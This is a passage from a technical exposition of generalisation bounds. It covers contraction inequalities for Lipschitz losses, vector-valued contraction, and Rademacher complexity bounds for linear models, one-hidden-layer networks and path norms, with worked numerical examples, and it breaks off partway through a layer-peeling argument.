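For a model output a and a label y of +1 or −1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ya) has slope 0 in a where ya > 1 and slope of size 1 where ya < 1. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−ya)) has slope of size 1/(1 + exp(ya)), which is always below 1. Both losses are therefore 1-Lipschitz in a on the whole real line.

The squared loss (a − y)² has slope 2(a − y), which grows without limit, so the loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded range. If outputs have size at most b and labels have size at most h, the slope has size at most 2(b + h). *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) subtracts y_i² from each loss, which leaves the complexity unchanged, and then applies contraction with ρ = 2(b + h).

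These losses can exceed 1, so the main theorem needs a change of scale. If the values of a loss lie in an interval of length c, shifting and dividing by c gives a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant ρ/c, the normalisation that *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses. Multiplying the resulting bound by c gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F,

L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2ρ R_n(F) + c √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

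The range of the loss affects only the last term. Take outputs between −1 and 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and a class with R_n(F) = 0.02:

| Loss | Formula | ρ | c | Sum of the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−ya)) | 1 | 1 | 0.052 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − ya) | 1 | 2 | 0.064 |
| Squared | (a − y)² | 4 | 4 | 0.209 |

Meir and Zhang also cover losses with no upper limit. They replace c with a quantity that controls how often the largest loss in the class takes very large values, and their last term is then twice as large for the same constant.

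A bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. When the sign of a is wrong, ya ≤ 0 and the hinge loss is at least 1. With the numbers in the table, a model with an average hinge loss of 0.05 on the training sample errs on at most 11.4% of the population. However, a model with a low error rate can still have a large hinge loss, because a correct output close to zero has a hinge loss of almost 1.

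### Why the 0–1 loss does not qualify

For a label of +1, outputs of 0.001 and −0.001 have 0–1 losses of 0 and 1, so the loss changes 500 times as much as the output. This ratio grows without bound as the two outputs approach zero from opposite sides, so the 0–1 loss is not ρ-Lipschitz for any ρ.

The contraction inequality fails for the 0–1 loss. Let F contain every function whose values lie between −s and s, and let the n inputs be distinct. For any signs ε_i, the function in F that matches them best takes the value s ε_i at x_i, so R̂_n(F) = s. Functions in F can take either sign at each input, so the 0–1 losses can form any pattern of zeros and ones. The supremum is reached when the loss is 1 wherever ε_i is positive and 0 elsewhere. On average half the signs are positive, so the loss class has complexity ½. For s = 0.001, this is 500 times the complexity of F. The hinge loss for the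 same F equals 1 − y_i f(x_i), and its complexity is exactly s, so contraction holds with equality.

For classifiers with outputs ±1, the identity R̂_n(G) = ½ R̂_n(F) matches the contraction bound with ρ = ½, because the 0–1 loss is ½-Lipschitz on the two points −1 and +1. But limits on a network's weights restrict its real-valued output, and taking the sign of that output reintroduces the jump in the loss. The usual solution is a 1/γ-Lipschitz loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as ya rises from 0 to γ.

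### The version with absolute values

Textbooks often cite a different inequality, Theorem 4.12 of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand's 1991 book *Probability in Banach Spaces*. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) uses it in the form

E sup_f | Σ ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)) | ≤ 2ρ E sup_f | Σ ε_i f(x_i) |,

provided that φ_i(0) = 0 for every i. The condition is necessary. If F contains only the zero function and every φ_i is the constant 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is about 0.8√n. Hsu (2020), in *Rademacher process*, deals with other functions by subtracting φ_i(0) from φ_i. This adds the average size of (1/n) Σ ε_i φ_i(0) to the complexity. For the hinge loss φ_i(0) = 1, so the extra amount is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

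Hsu omits the original proof because it involves a lot of case analysis, but the version without absolute values provides a short one. Add the zero function to F, which changes neither side because φ_i(0) = 0. Write T(f) for Σ ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)). Now sup T and sup (−T) are both at least 0, so the largest |T| is at most their sum. The two suprema have the same expected value, since reversing all the signs turns one into the other. Hence

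E sup |T| ≤ 2 E sup T ≤ 2ρ E sup Σ ε_i f(x_i),

and putting absolute values on the last sum can only increase it.

The factor 2, which comes from adding the two suprema, is necessary even for a sample of two points. Let F contain one function with outputs (1, 1) at x_1 and x_2 and another with outputs (−1, −1). Let φ_1(a) = a and φ_2(a) = −|a|, which are both 1-Lipschitz and zero at 0. Applying φ_1 to the first output and φ_2 to the second changes the two functions' outputs to (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

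| Signs (ε_1, ε_2) | sup of the absolute sum, before φ | sup of the absolute sum, after φ | sup of the plain sum, after φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Applying the functions φ_i doubles the average from 1 to 2 if it is defined with absolute values, but leaves it at 1 otherwise. So *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* can call the factor of 2 "generally unavoidable", and Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, calls it necessary.

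Maurer recounts that, after Rademacher complexity became popular in machine learning, researchers realised that most applications did not need the absolute value in its definition. Meir and Zhang point out that the definitions with and without the absolute value agree for any class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Applying ReLU to such a class generally destroys this property, because ReLU has no negative outputs.

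### A form for use inside networks

Absolute values reappear when contraction removes an activation function inside a network. A hidden layer outputs a vector, and bounding the next layer's contribution involves the length of a signed sum of such vectors. Length ignores sign, as the absolute value does, so each activation function removed this way introduces a factor of 2.

Ledoux and Talagrand also prove an inequality that makes the factor much cheaper. Let ψ be a convex increasing function and let φ be ρ-Lipschitz with φ(0) = 0. Then

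E sup_f ψ( Σ ε_i φ(f(x_i)) ) ≤ E sup_f ψ( ρ Σ ε_i f(x_i) ).

The condition φ(0) = 0 is needed here even without an absolute value. If F contains only the zero function, φ is the constant 1 and ψ is the exponential, the inequality fails, because the left side is the average of exp(Σ ε_i), which exceeds 1, and the right side is 1.

If ψ is also non-negative, then ψ(|z|) ≤ ψ(z) + ψ(−z), because |z| is either z or −z. Both terms have the same expected supremum by the symmetry of the signs, so

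E sup_f ψ( |Σ ε_i φ(f(x_i))| ) ≤ 2 E sup_f ψ( ρ Σ ε_i f(x_i) ).

The factor 2 now stands outside ψ. Take ψ(z) = exp(λz) for some λ > 0, apply Jensen's inequality on the left as in the proof of Massart's lemma, and take logarithms:

E sup_f |Σ ε_i φ(f(x_i))| ≤ (log 2)/λ + (1/λ) log E sup_f exp( λρ Σ ε_i f(x_i) ).

The multiplication by 2 becomes an addition of 0.69/λ, and one can choose λ to balance the two terms. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* makes this replacement at every layer of a deep network.

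*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses ψ(z) = max(0, z)². It finds that, for a class containing the zero function, applying an activation function multiplies the expected square of the largest signed sum by at most 2ρ². Taking the square root gives a factor of at most √2 ρ.

### Several outputs at once

A classifier with K classes outputs K scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x), and its loss depends on all of them. The most common loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of probabilities minus the vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient's Euclidean norm is at most √2, so the loss is √2-Lipschitz in that norm.

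The scalar inequality does not cover such losses. Researchers used to switch from random signs to Gaussian variables and apply Slepian's inequality, a theorem about the maxima of Gaussian processes. According to Maurer, this route relies on a highly nontrivial result and can cost a logarithmic factor. Maurer's own inequality stays with signs. If each h_i is a ρ-Lipschitz function of K scores in the Euclidean norm, then

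E sup_f Σ_i ε_i h_i(f(x_i)) ≤ √2 ρ E sup_f Σ_i Σ_k ε_ik f_k(x_i),

where the right-hand side has a separate random sign ε_ik for every score of every example, nK signs in all.

The proof follows Meir and Zhang up to the point where the Lipschitz condition produces ρ‖f(x_1) − f′(x_1)‖. With one output this is an absolute value, and swapping f and f′ removes it. A length is not linear in the scores, so the swap alone isn't enough. Maurer replaces the length by an average, using Khintchine's inequality in its sharp form: for every vector v,

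‖v‖ ≤ √2 E | Σ_k ε_k v_k |.

For v = (1, 1) the length is √2, and |ε_1 + ε_2| is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 1 and the two sides of Khintchine's inequality are equal. The constant √2 therefore cannot be smaller. Moving the supremum inside the new average can only increase the expression. The absolute value of a linear expression has now replaced the length, and the swap removes the absolute value as before.

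*Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) extends this to the convex-function form, with the factor √2 inside the convex function. The extension requires that the class contain the zero function and that each function h_i satisfy h_i(0) = 0.

### The inequality that one would like to have

The right-hand side of Maurer's inequality is awkward because of its extra signs. A more natural conjecture keeps one sign per example and replaces the absolute value of the signed sum by its length:

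E sup_f Σ ε_i h(f(x_i)) ≤ C ρ E sup_f ‖ Σ ε_i f(x_i) ‖,

with a constant C that works for every class. Maurer shows that it is false. Let the n inputs be the coordinate vectors e_1, …, e_n, let F be the linear maps T with spectral norm at most 1, and let h(v) = ‖v‖, which is 1-Lipschitz.

The supremum on the left is taken after the signs are drawn, so T can depend on them. One such T keeps e_i if ε_i = +1 and sends it to zero if ε_i = −1. This map never lengthens a vector, so it belongs to F, and Σ ε_i ‖T e_i‖ is the number of positive signs, which is n/2 on average. The left side is therefore at least n/2. On the right, linearity gives Σ ε_i T e_i = T(Σ ε_i e_i), which is no longer than Σ ε_i e_i for any T in F. That vector has length √n, so the right side is at most C√n. For n = 10,000, the left side is at least 5,000 and the right side is at most 100C. For any fixed C, n/2 exceeds C√n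 when n is large enough, so the conjecture fails.

In a plain signed sum of vectors, the signs can cause cancellation before the length is taken, whereas the loss takes the length of each vector before the signs are applied. A class with enough freedom can exploit this by setting its outputs to zero on some examples and not others. Maurer's inequality still holds in the example because its right-hand side is much larger than its left. With n outputs, the right-hand side is √2 times the expected sum of the singular values of an n-by-n matrix of random signs, which is about 1.2 n^(3/2), or 1.2 million for n = 10,000. Since h(Te_i) never exceeds 1, the left-hand side is then at most 10,000.

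*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities using p-stable variables* (Zatarain-Vera, 2019) extends Maurer's method to functions that are Lipschitz in the ℓp norm, (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p), for 1 < p < 2. It replaces the signs ε_ik with heavier-tailed random variables. The corresponding conjecture fails in this range too, because the same example compares n/2 with n^(1/p). At p = 1 both sides are of order n, and the paper leaves the conjecture open.

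### How the bound grows with the number of classes

If F allows every combination of one function from each of K scalar classes, the right-hand side of Maurer's inequality equals √2 ρ times the sum of the K classes' complexities. When these complexities are equal, that is √2 ρK times the complexity of one class. The factor is smaller under a norm constraint shared across the outputs. For linear maps x ↦ Wx with ‖W‖_F ≤ M, Maurer bounds the sum by M√K · B√n, which grows like √K.

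Another way to gain is to assume more about the loss. A function h is ρ-Lipschitz in the maximum norm if

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ ρ max_k |u_k − v_k|.

This is a stronger condition than the Euclidean one, since the largest coordinate of a vector is never longer than the vector. Taking the largest of K scores satisfies it with ρ = 1. The cross-entropy loss satisfies it with ρ = 2, because the absolute values of its partial derivatives sum to at most 2. For such losses, Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, prove a bound of

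C ρ √K · (largest single-output complexity) · (a logarithm to a power slightly above 3/2).

Foster and Rakhlin cover each scalar class with finitely many reference functions instead of comparing pairs. Every function in the class is within r of some reference function on all n examples. If all K scores are within r of their references, a loss that is ρ-Lipschitz in the maximum norm is within ρr of its value at those references. Combinations of references therefore cover the loss class. The number of combinations is the product of the K cover sizes, so its logarithm is K times as large as for one class, and the complexity depends on the square root of that logarithm. Converting the covers back into complexities introduces the logarithmic factor.

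| Result | Condition on the loss | Factor on the single-output complexity (ρ = 1) | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer, independent outputs | Euclidean | √2 K | 14 | 1,414 |
| Maurer, linear outputs with one Frobenius limit | Euclidean | √(2K) | 4.5 | 45 |
| Foster and Rakhlin | Maximum norm | √K, times C and logarithms | 3.2 × C × logs | 32 × C × logs |

The logarithms matter at realistic sizes. For outputs between −1 and 1 and a single-output complexity of 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about log(100)^1.5 ≈ 9.9. Even if C were 1, the result would improve on √2 K only when there are more than about 49 classes.

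Foster and Rakhlin's bound uses the single-output complexity on the worst possible sample of n inputs, while Maurer's inequality and the scalar one use the sample at hand. Foster and Rakhlin show by example that a √K bound would be false if it used the sample at hand. Let the inputs come in K types with n/K examples of each, let score k be s_k = ±1 on inputs of type k and 0 on all others, and let the loss be the largest score. Each output has small complexity on this sample because it is nonzero on only n/K examples. The loss on inputs of type k is max(s_k, 0), and the supremum can choose each s_k separately to fit the random signs of its own n/K examples. The loss class therefore has K/2 times the complexity of a single output. On the worst sample, where all n inputs have type k, the complexity of output k is √K times larger than on this sample, which is enough for the √K bound to hold.

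K-means clustering places K centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. For points and centres in the unit ball, Maurer's inequality bounds the gap by order K/√n, while Foster and Rakhlin obtain √(K/n) up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. With 100 centres, the leading terms differ by a factor of 10. Foster and Rakhlin also treat the ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When the component classes have equal complexity, the factor is K^(1/2 + 1/p) up to logarithms, which equals Maurer's K at p = 2 and approaches √K as p grows.

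Recent papers apply these inequalities with the old constants. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* uses Maurer's inequality for a loss that compares k + 2 vectors of d coordinates each, so each example has d(k + 2) signs. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) uses a version with absolute values and the factor 2√2, and notes that its results would carry over to other contraction inequalities if the loss satisfied a stronger Lipschitz condition.

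### The cost of using only the steepest slope

The contraction inequality uses only one property of a loss or activation function, its largest slope over the range of outputs. The inequality is loose where the function is flatter.

The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1. After ReLU, the values lie between 0 and 1, so the complexity is ½, but contraction gives an upper bound of 1. If the values lie between −3 and −1 instead, the class still has complexity 1, and ReLU turns every function into zero. The true complexity is then 0, while the contraction bound is still 1. For an activation function with bounded output, such as tanh, the gap between the bound and the true complexity can be arbitrarily large. When outputs range freely between −100 and 100, the complexity after tanh is at most 1, but the contraction bound is 100.

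Contraction uses the largest slope of the loss, ρ, even if the slope at the model's actual outputs is much smaller. For the squared loss with outputs and labels between −1 and 1, ρ = 4, which is the slope at an error of 2. If a model's errors are around 0.1, the slope there is only about 0.2. The logistic loss has a slope of magnitude 0.0067 at ya = 5, but contraction uses ρ = 1.

The version with a separate ρ_i for each example recovers some of this. Suppose every function in a class of linear models satisfies y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 on 9,000 of 10,000 examples. The hinge loss is constant on those examples, so ρ_i = 0 for them, and only 1,000 terms remain in the signed sum. For weight vectors of length at most M, the complexity bound falls from 0.01 MB to about 0.0032 MB.

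However, the condition must hold for every function in the class, not just the trained one. A class defined only by a limit on the size of the weights contains −f whenever it contains f, and if y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1, then −f lies on the steep part of the hinge loss at x_i. The complexity term is therefore the same for a network with zero hinge loss on every example as for any other network in the class.

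## How do bounded parameters limit the complexity of linear models and shallow networks?

Contraction leaves only the complexity of the model class F to bound. For linear models, the supremum over the class has an exact formula. The bound for networks with one hidden layer follows from the bound for linear models.

### Linear models

Let F contain the functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M, and let every input have length at most B. For fixed signs,

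(1/n) Σ ε_i w·x_i = (1/n) w · Σ ε_i x_i.

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point the same way. The best w therefore points along Σ ε_i x_i and has length M, so

R̂_n(F) = (M/n) E ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖.

The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, by Jensen's inequality. The squared length is the sum of ε_i ε_j x_i·x_j over all pairs (i, j). For i ≠ j the product ε_i ε_j averages to zero, and for i = j it equals 1, so only the terms ‖x_i‖² survive:

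R̂_n(F) ≤ (M/n) √( Σ ‖x_i‖² ) ≤ MB/√n.

The signed sum is a random walk of n steps, each of length at most B. Such a walk typically ends within about B√n of its start in any number of dimensions, so the input dimension d doesn't appear in the bound.

The bound can still depend on the dimension d through B. If each coordinate of x has size at most b, then x can be as long as b√d, and Rebeschini notes that the bound then grows with √d. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can have length 28. The middle expression in the bound is tighter when a few inputs are unusually long, because it depends on the root-mean-square length instead of the maximum. If 1% of the inputs have length 10 and the others have length 1, the root-mean-square length is 1.41, so this bound is about one seventh of the one with B = 10.

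Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, prove a matching lower bound. By Khintchine's inequality, which Maurer used for vector-valued contraction, the average size of each coordinate of Σ ε_i x_i is at least 1/√2 times its root-mean-square size. The expected length of a vector is at least the length of the vector of its coordinates' expected absolute values, so

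R̂_n(F) ≥ (M/(√2 n)) √( Σ ‖x_i‖² ).

If all inputs have length B, the complexity lies between 0.71 MB/√n and MB/√n. It equals MB/√n when the inputs are mutually perpendicular, because their signed sum then has the same length for every choice of signs. When the inputs are identical and n is large, it is about 0.80 MB/√n.

### A worked example

Take M = 10, B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and a 1-Lipschitz loss with values in [0, 1], such as the hinge loss capped at 1. The complexity of F is at most 10/√10,000 = 0.1, and contraction gives the same limit for the loss class. The main theorem then states that, with probability at least 95%, every model in the class satisfies

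L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + 2 × 0.1 + 0.012.

The capped hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a model with an average capped hinge loss of 0.05 on the sample misclassifies at most 26.2% of the population.

Almost all of the 0.212 comes from the complexity term, which is 0.2. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds only 0.009, but reducing the complexity term to 0.02 takes a million examples. A sharper calculation of the complexity can't help much, because the term is twice the complexity, which is at least 0.071 if all inputs have length 1.

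For the uncapped logistic loss, the last term is 0.122 instead of 0.012, because outputs in this class can reach ±10, and the loss varies by 10 over that interval.

### A limit on the sum of the weights

Another common constraint limits the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose that this sum is at most M₁ and that every input coordinate has size at most b. Each function in the class is then a weighted average of the 2d functions M₁x_1, −M₁x_1, …, M₁x_d, −M₁x_d, where x_j is the j-th coordinate of the input. Adding weighted averages to a class leaves its complexity unchanged, so only these 2d functions count. Massart's lemma also holds for functions with values between −s and s, if its bound is multiplied by s. Here s = M₁b, and

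R̂_n(F) ≤ M₁ b √( 2 log(2d) / n ).

The dimension now appears, but only inside a logarithm. Sonoda and colleagues include both linear bounds in their Lean library.

Which constraint gives the better bound depends on the weights. Take n = 10,000 and a million input coordinates, each +1 or −1, so that every input has length 1,000:

| Weight vector | Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm | Bound from the Euclidean norm | Bound from the ℓ1 norm |
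|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weights of size 1, the rest zero | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.54 |
| A million weights of size 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 53.9 |

The ℓ1 norm is better by a factor of 59 for the sparse vector, while the Euclidean norm is better by the logarithmic factor of 5.4 for the dense one.

The factor √log d is unavoidable in general. Awasthi and colleagues show this using n examples with d = 2^n coordinates, one for each pattern of n signs. Some coordinate always matches the random signs on all n examples, so the complexity is M₁, while the formula above gives about 1.2 M₁. They add that having so many coordinates is unrealistic in most applications.

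Their version of the ℓ1 bound also replaces b with the largest root-mean-square value of any coordinate, which helps with data such as word counts. If the entries are 0 or 1 and no word occurs in more than 1% of documents, the bound falls by a factor of 10.

### Covering a class that varies smoothly with its parameters

Both linear bounds use the fact that the output is linear in w. A more general method requires only that similar parameters give similar outputs. Let θ be a vector of p parameters with ‖θ‖ ≤ M, and suppose that for every input

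|f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ ρ ‖θ − θ′‖.

Linear models satisfy this condition with ρ = B. ReLU networks with one hidden layer satisfy it with ρ = √2 MB if θ contains all the weights.

A cover of a set at scale s is a finite list of its points such that every point in the set lies within s of one on the list. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Wu (2025), in *Statistical Foundation of Learning*, bounds the covering number of a ball of radius M in p-dimensional parameter space by comparing volumes. A largest possible set of parameter vectors in the ball, all more than s apart, is a cover, because any vector farther than s from all of them could be added to the set. Balls of radius s/2 around these vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius M + s/2. Since volume in p dimensions grows as the p-th power of the radius, the covering number is at most (1 + 2M/s)^p.

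Parameters within u/ρ of each other give outputs within u. At most N(u) = (1 + 2ρM/u)^p reference functions therefore approximate the whole class to within u. Replacing f by its nearest reference function changes (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) by at most u, and Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the references. If all outputs lie between −b and b,

R̂_n(F) ≤ u + b √( 2p log(1 + 2ρM/u) / n ).

With u = 1/√n, this is of order √(p/n) up to logarithms.

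### Dudley's entropy integral

A single scale is wasteful because it applies Massart's lemma to functions of full size b while demanding that they approximate the class finely. Richard Dudley's method of 1967, known as chaining, uses many scales at once. Measure the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference on the sample, and let N(u) be the covering number of F at scale u in this distance. Let c be an upper limit on the root-mean-square size of every function in F. The version that Sonoda and colleagues proved in Lean states that for every α between 0 and c/2,

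R̂_n(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ from α to c/2 of √(log N(u)) du.

The proof takes covers at the scales c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on, and approximates f by its nearest reference function in each. Then f is the sum of the differences between successive approximations, plus a small remainder. At scale u, the difference from the next coarser approximation has size at most u + 2u = 3u. Massart's lemma bounds the contribution of these differences by a multiple of u√(log N(u)/n). Finer covers contain more functions, but the differences between successive approximations are smaller. Adding the contributions over all scales gives the integral.

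Wu illustrates the gain from chaining with the non-decreasing functions from the real line to [0, 1]. Rounding such a function's values down to multiples of u approximates it to within u by a step function with about 1/u jumps. Each jump has about n possible places among the sample points, so N(u) is about n^(1/u). A single scale gives a bound of order (log n / n)^(1/3), and chaining gives one of order √(log n / n). For n = 10,000, these expressions are 0.097 and 0.030.

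For a class with p parameters, chaining removes the factor log n and leaves a bound of order ρM√(p/n). However, it introduces the constant 12, which can outweigh the gain from removing the logarithm. In the worked example with d = 100, the chaining integral bounds the complexity of the loss class by 0.69, while a single scale gives a bound of 0.20.

### Counting parameters or measuring weights

The table compares the covering bound with the norm-based one on the worked example. For each bound, it gives twice the complexity, which is the amount added to the gap before the 0.012. The covering bound uses the best value of u, and b is ½ because subtracting ½ from the loss leaves values between −½ and ½.

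| Input dimension d | Covering bound, one scale | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 (vacuous) | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | far above 1 (vacuous) | 0.20 |

The covering bound, which counts parameters, is tighter than the norm bound up to about 20 dimensions and looser beyond that. It depends weakly on the size of the weights because M appears only inside the logarithm. For d = 100, reducing M from 10 to 1 lowers the covering bound from 0.41 to 0.34 and the norm bound from 0.20 to 0.02.

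A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 101,000 parameters, so for n = 10,000 the covering bound is vacuous.

### One hidden layer with a limit on each neuron

Write the network as

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x),

where j runs over the m hidden neurons, w_j is the vector of weights entering neuron j, v_j is the weight leaving it and σ is ReLU. Suppose that every w_j has length at most M and that the vector v of outgoing weights has length at most A. Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, derive

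R̂_n(F) ≤ 2AMB √(m/n).

As in the linear case, the best v points along the signed sum of the hidden layer's outputs, so the complexity is A/n times the expected largest length of that sum. The sum has m coordinates, one for each neuron, and its length is at most √m times its largest coordinate in absolute value. All neurons have the same limit on their incoming weights, so the largest coordinate over all networks is the supremum for a single neuron:

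sup over ‖w‖ ≤ M of |Σ ε_i σ(w·x_i)|.

Contraction with absolute values removes σ at the cost of a factor 2. The linear bound limits what remains to MB√n.

The factor √m is unavoidable for this class. If all m neurons have the same incoming weights w and each outgoing weight is A/√m, the network computes A√m σ(w·x). The class therefore contains every single-neuron function multiplied by A√m. Since z = σ(z) − σ(−z), the linear functions have at most twice the complexity of the single neurons. If all inputs have length B, the complexity of the network class is therefore at least 0.35 AMB√(m/n).

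### The path norm

The bound above uses limits on single neurons, so it can differ between networks that compute the same function. ReLU satisfies σ(ca) = cσ(a) for every c ≥ 0, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged. For a network of ten neurons with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ = 1, B = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.2. Rescaling one neuron in this way raises M to 100 and the bound to 19.

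The path norm doesn't change under such rescaling:

P(f) = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, explain why it is the natural measure for ReLU. Dividing each w_j by its length gives a unit vector w̄_j, and moving the length to the outgoing weight gives

f(x) = Σ_j v_j ‖w_j‖ σ(w̄_j·x).

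The absolute values of the new outgoing weights add up to the path norm. If the path norm is at most P, the network is therefore a weighted average of the zero function and functions of the form Pσ(w·x) and −Pσ(w·x) with ‖w‖ = 1. As in the ℓ1 case, taking weighted averages doesn't raise the complexity. The complexity of the class is thus at most that of a single neuron with either sign, and the steps used above for one neuron give

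R̂_n(F) ≤ (P/n) E sup over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of |Σ ε_i σ(w·x_i)| ≤ 2PB/√n.

The bound does not depend on the width, and a network with one hidden neuron has exactly the same complexity as one with a million under the same limit P on the path norm. Ma and colleagues describe P as a fixed budget that can be divided among any number of neurons. Using the squared form of contraction reduces the factor of 2 in the bound to √2.

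The path norm is never larger than AM√m, so this bound is at least as tight as the previous one for every network. The table compares the two bounds for B = 1 and n = 10,000, with A and M set to the network's actual norms.

| Network | Width m | Path norm | Bound from limits on each neuron | Path-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons with \|v_j\| = ‖w_j‖ = 1, the rest zero | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
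| The same | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| The same | 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All neurons with \|v_j\| = 1/√m and ‖w_j‖ = 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| The same | 1,000 | 32 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The same | 100,000 | 316 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

In the first network the extra neurons do nothing, but the bound based on limits for single neurons still increases with them. In the second, the path norm grows as √m and the two bounds agree. The second case matters because, as Lei and Xie point out, theoretical analyses often set the outgoing weights to size 1/√m. A bound doesn't depend on the width only if the path norm stays fixed as the network grows, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. This is one reason for newer bounds that replace ‖w_j‖ by the distance of w_j from its initial value.

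*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* uses linear functions to prove a lower bound, and the same idea works here. Two neurons can compute w·x as σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x), with path norm 2‖w‖. Networks of path norm P therefore include every linear function with ‖w‖ ≤ P/2. If all inputs have length B, the complexity of these networks is at least 0.35 PB/√n, so no upper bound can improve on the rate 1/√n or the linear dependence on P.

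### Where the path norm comes from and how training affects it

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) builds its bounds for ReLU networks on the linear case, which it treats as a network of depth one. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) credits the path-norm bound to Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro. They use the ℓ1 norm of the incoming weights and show that the path norm is the smallest value that a product of layer norms can take over all rescalings of the network. For one hidden layer and the Euclidean norm, that product is the largest norm ‖w_j‖ of any hidden unit's incoming weights times the sum of the absolute output weights |v_j|. It equals the path norm when every w_j has the same length.

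Weight decay, a standard training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights, also limits the path norm. For each neuron,

|v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ ½ ( v_j² + ‖w_j‖² ),

with equality when |v_j| = ‖w_j‖. The path norm is therefore at most half the sum of all squared weights. If that sum is 20, the path norm is at most 10, and for B = 1 and n = 10,000 the complexity is at most 0.2. Rescaling can make the two sides equal without changing the function. Ma and colleagues conclude that minimising the sum of squares and minimising the path norm lead to the same functions, if both searches require every training example to have a correct output of size at least 1.

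The smallest path norm that meets this requirement can't increase with width, because a wider network can set its spare weights to zero. Ma and colleagues add that this minimum stops falling at n + 1 neurons, because any wider network has a counterpart with n + 1 neurons that gives the same outputs on all n training inputs and whose path norm is no larger. Up to that width, adding neurons can reduce the bound for the best-fitting network.

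### Other activation functions

The rescaling argument fails for activations such as tanh, because tanh(ca) is not c tanh(a). Wu's bound covers any ρ-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. If every w_j has length at most M and the |v_j| add up to at most A₁,

R̂_n(F) ≤ 2ρA₁MB/√n.

This is also free of the width for fixed A₁, but it charges every neuron for the longest incoming weight vector.

*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) approximates the activation by a small ReLU network and then applies the ReLU result. This gives a larger norm, the path norm plus Σ|v_j|, where the v_j are the outgoing weights. Lei and Xie object that a norm of this kind is of little use for wide networks, because the extra term can be large even if the incoming weights are tiny. If the network has width m and every outgoing weight has size 1/√m,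 the extra term is √m, which is 316 at a width of 100,000.

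## How does the bound depend on depth and layer norms?

The argument for one hidden layer used the linear bound and contraction once each. A deeper network needs contraction at every hidden layer, and the constant that each use introduces determines whether the result is useful for ten layers. Suppose that each weight matrix has its own Frobenius norm limit, ‖W_j‖_F ≤ M_j, and write Π for the product M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_D.

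### Peeling off one layer at a time

Peeling bounds the complexity of a network by that of a network with one layer fewer, and repeats the step until only the inputs remain. Let h_j(x) be the vector of outputs of hidden layer j, so that h_0(x) = x, h_j(x) = σ(W_j h_{j−1}(x)) and f(x) = W_D h_{D−1}(x). For given signs, let

T_j = sup ‖Σ ε_i h_j(x_i)‖,

where the supremum runs over all permitted weights in the first j layers.

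As with one hidden layer, the best output weights point along the signed sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so n R̂_n(F) = M_D E T_{D−1}.

For a hidden layer, let w_k be the k-th row of W_j, which holds the weights entering neuron k. Since σ(ca) = cσ(a) for every c ≥ 0, the neuron's output is ‖w_k‖ times the output it would have with the unit vector w̄_k = w_k/‖w_k‖. The squared length of Σ ε_i h_j(x_i) is then

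Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ( Σ_i ε_i σ(w̄_k·h_{j−1}(x_i)) )².

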